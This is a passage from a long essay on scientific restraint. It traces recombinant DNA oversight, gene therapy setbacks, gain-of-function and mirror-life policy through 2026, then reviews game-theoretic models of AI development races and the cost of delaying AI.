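The NIH began to relax its guidelines late in 1978. Biologists had found that the genes of animals and plants contain long interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of human DNA in a bacterium would rarely make a working protein, harmful or not. In March 1979 NIH scientists published a direct test of the danger that had worried Pollack. They put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. By the early 1980s most experiments with the laboratory strain needed only ordinary good practice, and the NIH had let Lilly grow its insulin-making bacteria in tanks far larger than ten litres.

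The Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin in October 1982, about five months after Lilly applied, which was very fast for a new drug. Regulators could draw on decades of experience with animal insulin. By the mid-1990s, Lilly's product made up more than 60% of American insulin sales.

This promise came true only about eight years after the New York Times reported it. For the average patient, though, the improvement was modest, because later trials found that human and animal insulin controlled blood sugar about equally well. The main gain was a supply that no longer depended on slaughterhouses. A hepatitis B vaccine followed in 1986 and genetically engineered crops in the 1990s, but the promised crops that would make their own fertiliser did not arrive.

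Growth hormone provides a better argument for speed. Doctors used to treat some unusually short children with hormone from the glands of dead people, and a few batches carried Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. About 120 people treated in France died of it, most of them infected between 1983 and 1985. Genentech had used bacteria to make a safe version in 1979, but American regulators did not approve it until October 1985. If the moratorium and the early rules delayed it by even a year, people may have died as a result. This is uncertain because trials and manufacturing took up much of the time. Nobody in 1974 could have known about the danger.

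### The Soviet weapons programme

While American scientists were debating accidents, the Soviet government was secretly funding research into using the same science in weapons. It had helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. The convention bans biological weapons but lets countries keep germs and toxins for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This exemption was hard to avoid, because laboratories have to handle germs to make vaccines against them. But the convention provided for no inspections, so other governments had little chance of telling a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory.

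*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how a group of scientists around Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded Soviet leaders in the early 1970s that the new biology had military uses. Soviet genetics had never fully recovered from its suppression under Stalin, and the scientists' argument won their field a great deal of money. The government set up Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and medicines. At its height, the whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

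In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it had existed.

Here the civilian promise was mainly a disguise, and the more likely motive was military fear. Many Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

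Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, where Baltimore had kept weapons off the agenda. An open discussion of weapons seems very unlikely to have stopped the Soviet programme, since Soviet leaders had already approved it and were hiding it from most of their own biologists. But the discussion might have led more people to ask how anyone would check that countries were obeying the convention.

### Two readings of Asilomar

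Berg and many other scientists remembered the episode as a success. Researchers stopped before anyone forced them to, started again under strict rules, and loosened the rules as they learned more. Cook-Deegan largely agrees and calls the creation of guidelines that adapted to new knowledge a "remarkable success". Scientists have since cited Asilomar when proposing other moratoria in biology.

Much of the record supports them. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, few people broke the guidelines, and no known outbreak has come from the kind of experiment that the 1974 letter described. However, the absence of outbreaks is weak evidence that the precautions worked. If the experiments were never dangerous, the precautions were still reasonable but prevented no harm. The NIH also based some of its first relaxations of the guidelines on expert judgement, before the results of the mouse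 experiment were published.

Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), were more critical. They argued that the scientists reduced the question of who should control a powerful technology to a technical one about germs escaping from laboratories, which scientists were best placed to answer. Krimsky and Wright have good evidence for this. The organisers excluded human genetic engineering and weapons from the discussion. They also considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but did not invite him after he proposed talking about eugenics and who would direct the research. Most participants knew little or nothing about the patent application.

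The wider questions persisted. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025), many Americans saw recombinant DNA as the arrival of the engineered humans that writers had predicted since the 1960s, even though researchers were mostly working with bacteria and viruses. These concerns came up in Cambridge, Washington and Congress, and the NIH added non-scientists to its advisory committee. But commercial control got little attention until companies and universities had made their arrangements. By the summer of 1978, all three insulin teams had corporate funding.

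The organisers had a practical defence for keeping the agenda narrow. They had three and a half days, and a meeting that also took on eugenics and germ warfare might have agreed on nothing. But this is a better defence of one conference's agenda than of leaving the wider questions for later. Giving outsiders a say also didn't necessarily mean stopping the research. The Cambridge committee listened to both sides for months and then allowed the research, and Biogen opened a laboratory in the city in 1982.

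## Gene therapy, pathogen research and mirror life, 1990–2026

The Asilomar organisers had kept human genetic engineering off their agenda. On 14 September 1990, doctors at the NIH used it to treat the first authorised patient, Ashanti DeSilva, a four-year-old with an inherited immune deficiency. They took some of her white blood cells, added a working copy of the gene she lacked, and returned the cells to her. She grew up healthy, but she also kept taking the missing enzyme as a drug, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped.

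The promise of gene therapy was that if one faulty gene made a child ill, a working copy should make the child well. W. French Anderson, who led the trial, wrote in 1995 that he expected doctors to use gene therapy regularly within 20 years. The NIH was already spending about $200 million a year on the field, and regulators had approved more than 100 trials.

That December a panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky told the NIH that no trial had yet clearly shown that gene therapy worked. The panel blamed researchers and their sponsors for "overselling" their results, and wanted more laboratory work on the viruses used to carry genes into cells.

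The rules nevertheless became looser. The NIH's recombinant DNA committee reviewed proposed trials in public. Companies complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviewed the trials, and some AIDS activists thought the extra step kept dying people from getting treatments. In 1997 the committee lost its power to reject a trial, although it could still discuss unusual ones. Hopes of a cure were only part of the reason for the change, since the duplicate reviews were a real nuisance.

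### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a liver disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The severe form kills many babies within weeks of birth, but his was mild, and he controlled it with drugs and a low-protein diet. On 13 September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused his liver with a modified cold virus carrying the gene he needed. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

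The trial was meant to find a safe dose, and Gelsinger knew that it would not cure him. He volunteered to help babies with the disease. The researchers had first considered testing the treatment on dying newborns, but the university's ethicist, Arthur Caplan, advised them that desperate parents could not give free consent. His argument was humane, but it meant that the volunteers were people who could live without the treatment.

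FDA inspectors found that Gelsinger's ammonia had been above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion. Several earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions that the researchers should have reported promptly and that should have stopped the trial. Monkeys had died after high doses of similar viruses, but the consent form did not mention these deaths. Other researchers using this kind of virus had also left problems unreported. When the NIH asked for their records, they sent in 691 reports of serious illness or death, only 39 of which the NIH had previously received.

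James Wilson, the director of the Pennsylvania institute, had founded Genovo, a company that paid for about a fifth of the institute's budget and had rights to its discoveries. He and the university both owned shares in the company. The consent form disclosed a financial interest but not its size. In 2005 the university and a participating Washington hospital paid the government just over $1 million to settle the case. The researchers accepted restrictions on their clinical work, and nobody admitted wrongdoing.

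No investigator showed that money had changed a particular decision. Researchers who sincerely believed they were close to saving babies might also have treated the warning signs as manageable. That is a good reason to have someone outside the project decide when to stop it, whatever the researchers' motives.

### The slow arrival of gene therapy

The FDA halted the Pennsylvania institute's human trials in January 2000, and many investors lost interest in the field. A few months later, doctors in Paris reported gene therapy's first clear success, in babies with another immune deficiency. But the virus they used sometimes switched on a cancer gene. Within a few years, five of the 20 boys treated in Paris and London had developed leukaemia, and one had died. The FDA suspended similar American trials.

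Most of the boys still gained a working immune system, and a bone marrow transplant was also dangerous for a child without a matched donor. Patients and their families could reasonably accept a large risk because they would also receive the benefit.

The United States approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, in December 2017, so Anderson's prediction was not far off. In 2019 it approved a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, which usually kills babies or leaves them on a ventilator. All 15 babies in the first trial were alive at 20 months and breathing without permanent help, compared with about 8% of babies in earlier records. The treatment uses a virus that Wilson's laboratory found after his human trials ended, through the kind of research that Orkin and Motulsky had recommended. Cystic fibrosis was one of the main diseases that people in the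 1990s hoped gene therapy would treat, but the breakthrough was an ordinary pill.

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a disease closely related to Gelsinger's. They designed a gene-editing drug for him alone in about six months, and he needed less medicine after receiving it. The same year, two teenagers died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. The FDA had widened its approval of Elevidys in 2024 although the main trial had missed its goal. Parents had pressed hard for the therapy because their sons were losing the ability to walk and few other treatments existed.

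### Bird flu in ferrets

Most of the risk of a new treatment falls on the patient who tries it, but an experiment with a contagious virus can endanger people who have no part in it. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people with confirmed infections, nearly all of whom had caught it from birds.

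The NIH had funded both teams. In December the government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Three NIH leaders, Anthony Fauci, Gary Nabel and Francis Collins, defended the research in the Washington Post under the headline "A flu virus risk worth taking". They argued that officials who knew which mutations to look for could spot a dangerous strain in poultry early, and that manufacturers could start making vaccines sooner.

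In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day halt, which they extended to a year. Unlike some of the biologists who stopped work in 1974, they had no doubt that the experiments should continue, and they wanted time to explain the benefits. They lost fairly little by pausing. In March the advisers reversed their position, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case, and both papers appeared within months.

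The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued against such research in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), saying its defenders had overstated the benefits. Most countries tested too few animals, too slowly, to catch a dangerous strain in time. The same mutation could also have different effects in different strains, so a list of dangerous mutations from one virus might mislead people about the next. Vaccine makers would still need the strain that was spreading. Lipsitch and Galvani preferred safer research, such as work on single virus proteins or on vaccines against many strains.

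They also estimated the risk. American records suggested about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years that a high-containment laboratory operated. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of at least one infection would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Most such infections would probably go no further, but one might start a pandemic. Fouchier replied in 2015 that the average laboratory was the wrong comparison, because his had extra barriers and vaccinated its staff. He estimated that his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Nobody could test that estimate, and it made little allowance for mistakes that the designers hadn't thought of.

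The benefits are also hard to measure. American officials compare new bird flu samples with lists of worrying mutations, some of which came from the ferret experiments. When COVID-19 appeared in 2020, however, Moderna used the new virus's genetic sequence to design its vaccine within days. Researchers then tested the vaccine in mice, using a virus they had adapted to infect mice. Adapting a virus to a new host counts as gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities, but a virus adapted to mice is not necessarily more dangerous to people. The medical case for some gain-of-function research was therefore much stronger than the case for the ferret experiments.

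### The funding pause and the review system

Accidents did more than the argument over benefits to cause the next halt. In the summer of 2014, a government laboratory in Atlanta may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers at the NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It allowed exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The NIH soon let several projects resume, including some that adapted the MERS virus to mice.

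The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a committee to review the riskiest proposals. The new rules did not count a virus as "enhanced" if researchers had modified it to make vaccines or for surveillance. This civilian exemption had a sensible purpose, since manufacturers routinely adapt flu viruses to grow well in eggs. But scientists also gave vaccines and surveillance as their main reasons for the disputed experiments. By 2022 the committee had reviewed only three projects.

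The pandemic made restraint far more popular, because many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. Scientists still disagree about whether it did. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), treated a laboratory accident as the likely cause of COVID-19. It also promised that the restrictions would make research safer "without impeding U.S. innovation", implying that they would have no drawbacks.

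According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days later. Trump had asked for detailed rules within 120 days, but the policy containing them, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

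The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily or resist treatment. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of them and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". An independent body will review borderline proposals. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, which is easy to follow but misses anything new. The new definition could cover almost any microbe, so scientists have to guess how reviewers will judge their work.

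The definition worries people on both sides. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports Lipsitch's concern that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. It adds that officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads fairly slowly and is usually treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts said the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The argument that delaying research does harm is more convincing for tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year, than for a flu strain that doesn't yet exist.

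The U.S. policy does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures against biological weapons, and agencies can ask for a review within 30 days in an emergency or for national security. It also leaves a gap similar to the one in the 1976 guidelines, because companies and institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up comparable oversight. Binding them would require a new law.

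Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue instructions, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the instructions and the independent review body are both in place. Separately, in August the NIH (2026) proposed replacing its nearly 50-year-old recombinant DNA guidelines with a biosafety policy for all biohazards.

### The case against mirror bacteria

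The policy also rules out federal funding for a mirror bacterium, an organism that nobody has made. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would reverse every such molecule. Its molecules would have the same parts, but they would fit those of ordinary life about as well as a left glove fits a right hand.

This poor fit makes single mirror molecules attractive as medicines, because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down and a drug made from them might last longer. Mirror bacteria might one day manufacture such molecules cheaply. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a February 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to support. They settled on mirror bacteria as a strong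 candidate. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that Chinese and European public funders also supported work in this direction.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, advised against building them. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), argued that the reversed handedness that makes mirror drugs last would also protect mirror bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Some bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, so mirror versions might survive outdoors and infect people, animals and plants. Medicines could protect some people, but treating whole forests and oceans would be impossible.

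Most of the group had been sceptical at first, and some outsiders still are. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that some mirror molecules provoke strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington doubted that the bacteria would compete well with ordinary ones. Perrin and Ellington may be right, but building the organism would be a poor way to find out, because an escape might be irreversible and researchers can study immune responses to mirror molecules without making a living cell.

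So far the advice seems to have worked. Two of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for such work, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that the World Health Organization and the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers have published explanations of the risks, and that the British government has promised to work on reducing them. A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is drafting recommendations for governments. These are mostly statements and funding decisions, and a laboratory with its own money could ignore them.

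### Why mirror bacteria were easier to give up

Adamala and colleagues wrote that the potential benefits of mirror bacteria were too limited to justify the risks. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without bacteria, so a ban would do little harm to patients waiting for mirror drugs. Jesse Gelsinger had volunteered for a gene therapy trial to help babies with a fatal disease and little other hope, but no patient group was waiting for mirror bacteria and no company had any to sell.

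The benefits of mirror life were also distant. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that the first mirror organism is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. The scientists who gave up the goal of creating one lost an exciting project, but few had to close a laboratory. The flu researchers of 2012, by contrast, already had grants, trained staff and finished papers, and their work promised benefits against a disease that kills hundreds of thousands of people every year.

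Restraint may have been easier because the danger seemed so much greater. That probably explains a good deal, but it can't explain everything, since Lipsitch thought the ferret experiments might start a pandemic that killed millions, and they resumed after a year's pause. A better test is the disagreement over mirror ribosomes among people who already accept that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. A mirror ribosome would not be alive, but it would be a large step towards a mirror cell, and it might make mirror drugs much cheaper.

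Scientists who agreed not to make mirror bacteria have not reached the same agreement about mirror ribosomes. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told BBC Science Focus that he would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but that he could accept it if nobody then put it into a living organism or synthetic cell. Others see it as a useful tool that is still far from a living cell. The danger is smaller than with a whole bacterium, and the benefit is larger and closer, so it is hard to say which matters more.

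Adamala and colleagues made their proposal easier to accept by exempting mirror molecules and most research on synthetic cells. Sebastian Oehm, one of the group, benefits from this exemption because he runs a company that works on mirror proteins. The exemption still seems reasonable, because mirror proteins cannot reproduce. The negotiators of 1932 could not separate airliners from bombers as clearly. But mirror drugs and mirror bacteria may become harder to separate as chemists make larger mirror molecules and biologists get closer to building ordinary cells from scratch. Oehm told BBC Science Focus that a safe line has to be some way short of the final step, and that research was already eroding some of the possible lines.

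The promise of a cure is one reason to build a mirror organism. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, suggest that a government might also want one as a weapon if it believed it could control the organism. They advise the United States to commit to never building one, even if it suspects that another country is trying, and to work openly with Chinese scientists on the risks. They fear that an effort limited to American allies could provoke the race it was meant to prevent. Eleven days before they published this advice, the United States prohibited federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". That policy still allows other kinds of collaboration, and private groups have already begun to collaborate. In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament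 Association jointly declared that mirror organisms "should never be created".

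## How researchers have modelled and compared these races

The arguments over bird flu and mirror bacteria each concerned one technology, but sociologists have looked for patterns in the effects of promises across many. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models in which they can vary the size of a promised benefit and work out how the race changes.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

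Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises "are converted into requirements". Suppose an engineer says that a new filter could make sea water drinkable at a tenth of today's cost. At first this is only an opportunity. Once a ministry has paid for the work, several groups feel obliged to produce the filter, even though nobody has made one yet. The engineer has to show progress towards the promised cost, the officials who approved the money have to defend their decision, and officials in other countries start asking why they have no such programme.

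Van Lente followed this process in a research project at the chemical company Akzo, where expectations protected the project and influenced what the researchers worked on. He also studied the growth of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. The programmes that other countries launched in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project fit the pattern well.

Promises matter most when there is nothing to sell yet, because researchers have little else to offer investors. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, use animal-to-human organ transplants as their main example. They also suggest that competition produces promises. When existing markets are crowded, companies compete for markets that do not exist yet, and they look further ahead as competition grows fiercer. If they are right, some of the extravagant promises that accompany a race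 are a result of it rather than a cause.

Enthusiasm for hydrogen cars may have both helped and hindered their development. Carmakers and filling station builders each hesitate to invest before the other does, and a promise that gets enough attention can persuade both to go ahead. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde found that the excitement about hydrogen, which ended in disappointment, set off both a real innovation race and a "rhetorical expectations race", in which people competed over their forecasts.

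Such disappointments are common. Joly and Le Renard (2021) point out that technologies can take decades to deliver what their advocates promised. Advocates who have to convince many different audiences are also tempted to oversell. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers who have studied the subject since 2002, considers early hopes "often vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes".

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is an editorial on this research, which by then had a name and a small literature. The field's main idea is easier to illustrate than to test, since an official who funds a project because of a promise looks much like one who funds it because the idea is good. Most of what sociologists learn also comes from promises that somebody accepted.

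### A race between two developers

Mathematical models avoid this problem by leaving out most of the history. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race to build the first powerful AI in five steps:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*. A large *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
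3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity, the loss a team feels when a rival wins.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. Both choose the same *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team now lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e*, but only if the AI works, so the team gains *d* × *s* × *e*. It also pays a price, because it would have won half the time anyway and those victories are now riskier by *d*. That costs it *d* ÷ 2. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

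*s* × *e* = 1/2, so *s* = 1 ÷ (2*e*).

If each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster (enmity *e* = 1), both choose a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity is 0.5 or less, neither team gains by cutting safety, so both take every precaution.

A small addition to the model shows what a promise does. Let everyone gain *B* from a working AI, whoever builds it, and let the winner also get a prize *P*. Enmity is then the prize as a share of what the winner gets:

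*e* = *P* ÷ (*B* + *P*).

With a shared benefit of 20 and a prize of 80, enmity is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 37.5%. If somebody convinces both teams that the shared benefit is 80, enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk disappears, because each team has too much to lose from a disaster and less to fear from a rival's success. If the prize then grows to 320, enmity rises back to 0.8 and the risk returns.

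In this model, a bigger promise of shared benefits makes a race safer, whereas in Bostrom's surgery argument a bigger benefit justifies a bigger risk. The conclusions differ because Armstrong and colleagues leave out the harm done by delay. In their model, complete safety can lose a team the race, but nobody dies while the teams are being careful. The model therefore covers the rival-gain argument but not the cost-of-delay argument. It is also hard to raise *B* without raising *P*, since persuading the public that AI will cure cancer probably also persuades investors that the patents will be valuable.

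Adding competitors raises the chance of disaster, from zero with two teams to 60% with five when enmity stays at 0.5. Information can also raise the risk. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the risk is 56% by their formulas, and if both capabilities are public it is 42%. A team that knows it is weak has little reason to be careful because it can hardly win without cutting corners on safety, and two teams that know they are close have a strong reason to take less care than each other.

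This last result depends heavily on the assumptions. Secrecy might reduce the temptation to cut corners in a single race, but it also makes promises to slow down harder to trust. According to Gan's summary of recent models, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

### Leaders, laggards and winners' prizes

Real rivals seldom start level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states, one of which is behind. A weak laggard, or one that is only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it draws level. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy is more dangerous, because it may use the technology before learning to make it safe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of this literature, highlights another result from the model, that spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages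 states to use an immature technology sooner.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of disaster may not slow a race. A company with no competitors often gains by waiting to learn more before it makes a risky investment, but a company in a race loses most of that gain because a rival may get there first. If an AI disaster would hurt everyone equally, whoever caused it, a developer faces the same loss whether it launches first or second, so even a very large loss doesn't affect the choice between them. This argument assumes that each developer thinks its rival's launch would be about as dangerous as its own, and that nothing it does will stop the rival. If restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely, the risk of disaster does give developers a reason to hold back.

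*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful about self-interest. Two countries can each race or observe a moratorium. The winner gets 1 if nothing goes wrong and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and does the same work as enmity. A country that wins by racing avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, and one that wins during its own moratorium always avoids it. Suppose two equal countries each have a 50% chance of winning, and that a country which races alone raises its chance to 80%. The average payoffs are then:

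| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if *W* = 0.2 | Payoff if *W* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Moratorium | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Race | Moratorium | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Race | Race | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Moratorium | Race | 0.74 | 0.47 |

With the larger prize, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off under a moratorium. Trust alone would not stop them from racing, so somebody has to shrink the prize or punish racing. With the smaller prize, each country prefers a moratorium as long as it expects the other to observe one, and races only if it expects the other to race. In this case, the countries mainly need good reason to believe each other.

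Advocates of racing usually describe something like the first case. *Against racing to AGI* argues that they overestimate what the winner would gain, understate the dangers, and forget that racing makes a rival more likely to race. The first mistake matters so much because, as the table shows, overestimating the gain can make restraint look foolish to the people deciding, even when it is possible.

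Beliefs about danger can have a similar effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to go while safety research advances, and a disaster becomes possible once either firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low enough, the firms race and cannot sustain an arrangement to stay level with safety research. Firms that are tied and slightly ahead of it may both pause, but firms that are far ahead race. One reason is the assumption that risk grows more and more slowly as a firm gets further ahead, so a firm already far ahead adds little danger by going further. That would be an argument for slowing down early.

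A promise of benefits can also encourage restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to work roughly this way. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard falls within a certain range.

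Nobody has measured enmity or the winner's advantage for a real government or company, so none of these models can forecast what will happen. They are more useful for finding out which beliefs an argument for racing depends on.

### What a year's delay costs

The cost-of-delay argument is easier to put into numbers. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose that AI could prevent all of these deaths but might also kill everyone, and that somebody proposes waiting a year to make it safer. The wait costs 60 million lives. Counting only people now alive, it breaks even if it lowers the probability of killing everyone by

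60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

The break-even point changes in proportion to the share of deaths that AI could prevent. It is a little under 0.4 percentage points if AI could prevent half of deaths, and about 0.07 if it could prevent a tenth. Even if new medicines took 20 years to reach everybody, a year's delay would eventually lead to about as many deaths as if they reached everybody immediately, because it would push the whole schedule back by a year.

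The calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while a catastrophe took an average of 40 years from everybody, the break-even point would fall to a quarter of 0.7, or less than 0.2. If AI could make old people young again, as Bostrom assumes, their age would hardly matter. So the case for haste relies on two separate promises, that AI will prevent most deaths and that it will greatly extend life.

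Whether a year of safety work would reduce the risk by 0.7 points depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Suppose each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 20%, the first year removes 2 points, and waiting is well worth it. If it starts at 2%, the first year removes only 0.2 points, and waiting loses more lives than it saves. The lives lost and saved are about equal at a starting risk of 7%. Two people who agree about the value of a life can therefore disagree about a delay because one puts the starting risk at 3% and the other at 15%.

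Bostrom's own model gives a shorter delay than this, partly because of how it treats death rates. He assumes that without superintelligence people die at a constant 2.5% a year, which gives the average person 40 more years. The actual rate is about 0.7%, because so many people are young. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. With the actual death rate, it gives nearly twelve years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay would still be measured in years.

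He also expects a delay to do the most good just after developers are able to build superintelligence and before they release it. Safety should improve fastest then, because researchers can learn more from a finished system than from guessing about it in advance. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A country or company can follow this advice only if it is far enough ahead to pause, and he puts the leader's present advantage at a few months.

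Bostrom worries that even a sensible pause could go wrong. A national security exemption would, he fears, push AI work from civilian laboratories into military ones, and campaigning for a pause might intensify the race by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance. He thinks a leader that voluntarily paused until it had used up its lead would cause fewer of these problems than a government ban.

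### Whose lives count

People who count future generations would accept a year's delay for a much smaller reduction in risk than 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

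The 2003 and 2026 papers conflict less than they appear to. The 2003 paper already said that someone who cares only about people who are alive now or certain to live would have to balance safety against speed, because rapid progress might be the only way to save those people from old age. The 2026 paper works out that balance.

Most people probably hold a mixture of the two views. They care more about their neighbours than about people a million years from now, but they would think human extinction meant losing more than the eight billion people alive today. Even a small weight on future generations greatly changes the sum, because there could be so many of them.

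Another problem with averages is that Bostrom's simplest calculation can justify killing a large part of the population for certain if the survivors live long enough. This follows from his footnote saying that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His later calculations allow for people's reluctance to gamble, which makes the results somewhat more cautious. He also concedes that people have different interests in timing. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so on his assumptions they should want superintelligence sooner than healthy young people do.

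In a race, a few developers may decide for everyone how much risk to accept. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-off danger of launching AI against the other dangers people face while they wait. In that model, a risk of a few per cent can look rational for humanity, and people who care only about their own survival should accept more. Binder adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, since it might encourage such people to launch.

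### Technologies that people held back

The models assume that people want the technology badly enough to compete for it. In many past cases, people wanted a technology but held back. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) lists some of these under the heading "Restraint is not radical". They are technologies that Grace guesses were valuable but advanced far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and new recreational drugs.

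Vaccines against strep A did not set off a race, despite a very strong argument against delay. The bacterium causes about 500,000 deaths a year, yet American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s. One likely reason there was no race is that most of the victims live in poor countries, so the winning company would not have earned much. In the race model, this corresponds to a small prize for the winner despite an enormous shared benefit.

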